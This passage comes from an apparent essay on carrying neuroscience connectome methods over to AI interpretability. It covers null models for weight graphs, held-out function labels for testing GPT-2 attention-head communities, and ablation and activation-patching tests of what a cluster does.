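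Better data would not solve every problem, though. Standard methods revealed little about the microprocessor Jonas and Kording studied, even with a complete map of it, and a ring attractor would have no meaningful internal boundaries even if every weight were known. Clustering in AI is most likely to succeed where a network divides its work among parts, and exact weights make that division easier to detect but not more common.

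### Practices that carry over

Null models used for connectomes apply directly to AI weight graphs, but they need to suit the network. For a ReLU network, researchers should put the neurons on a common scale, then shuffle the weights while preserving the layers and, as far as possible, each neuron's total incoming and outgoing weight. Clustering the same network before training would show which groups were already present in its starting weights.

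As with BANC's clusters, researchers can use function labels to test GPT-2's communities fairly only if they hide some of the labels. They could hide the known functions of half the labelled heads, predict them from the other labelled heads in each community, and compare the results with predictions based on layer alone. If the community-based predictions were no more accurate, the communities would add no information about a head's function beyond what its layer provides.

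Before applying a removal test like Hod and colleagues', researchers should state which ability a cluster supports and which abilities should survive without it. Patching can test the cluster's proposed function more precisely. If a cluster is supposed to represent the identity of a person in a sentence, copying its activity from a sentence about Mary into one about John should make the model answer "Mary" without changing the rest of its answer.
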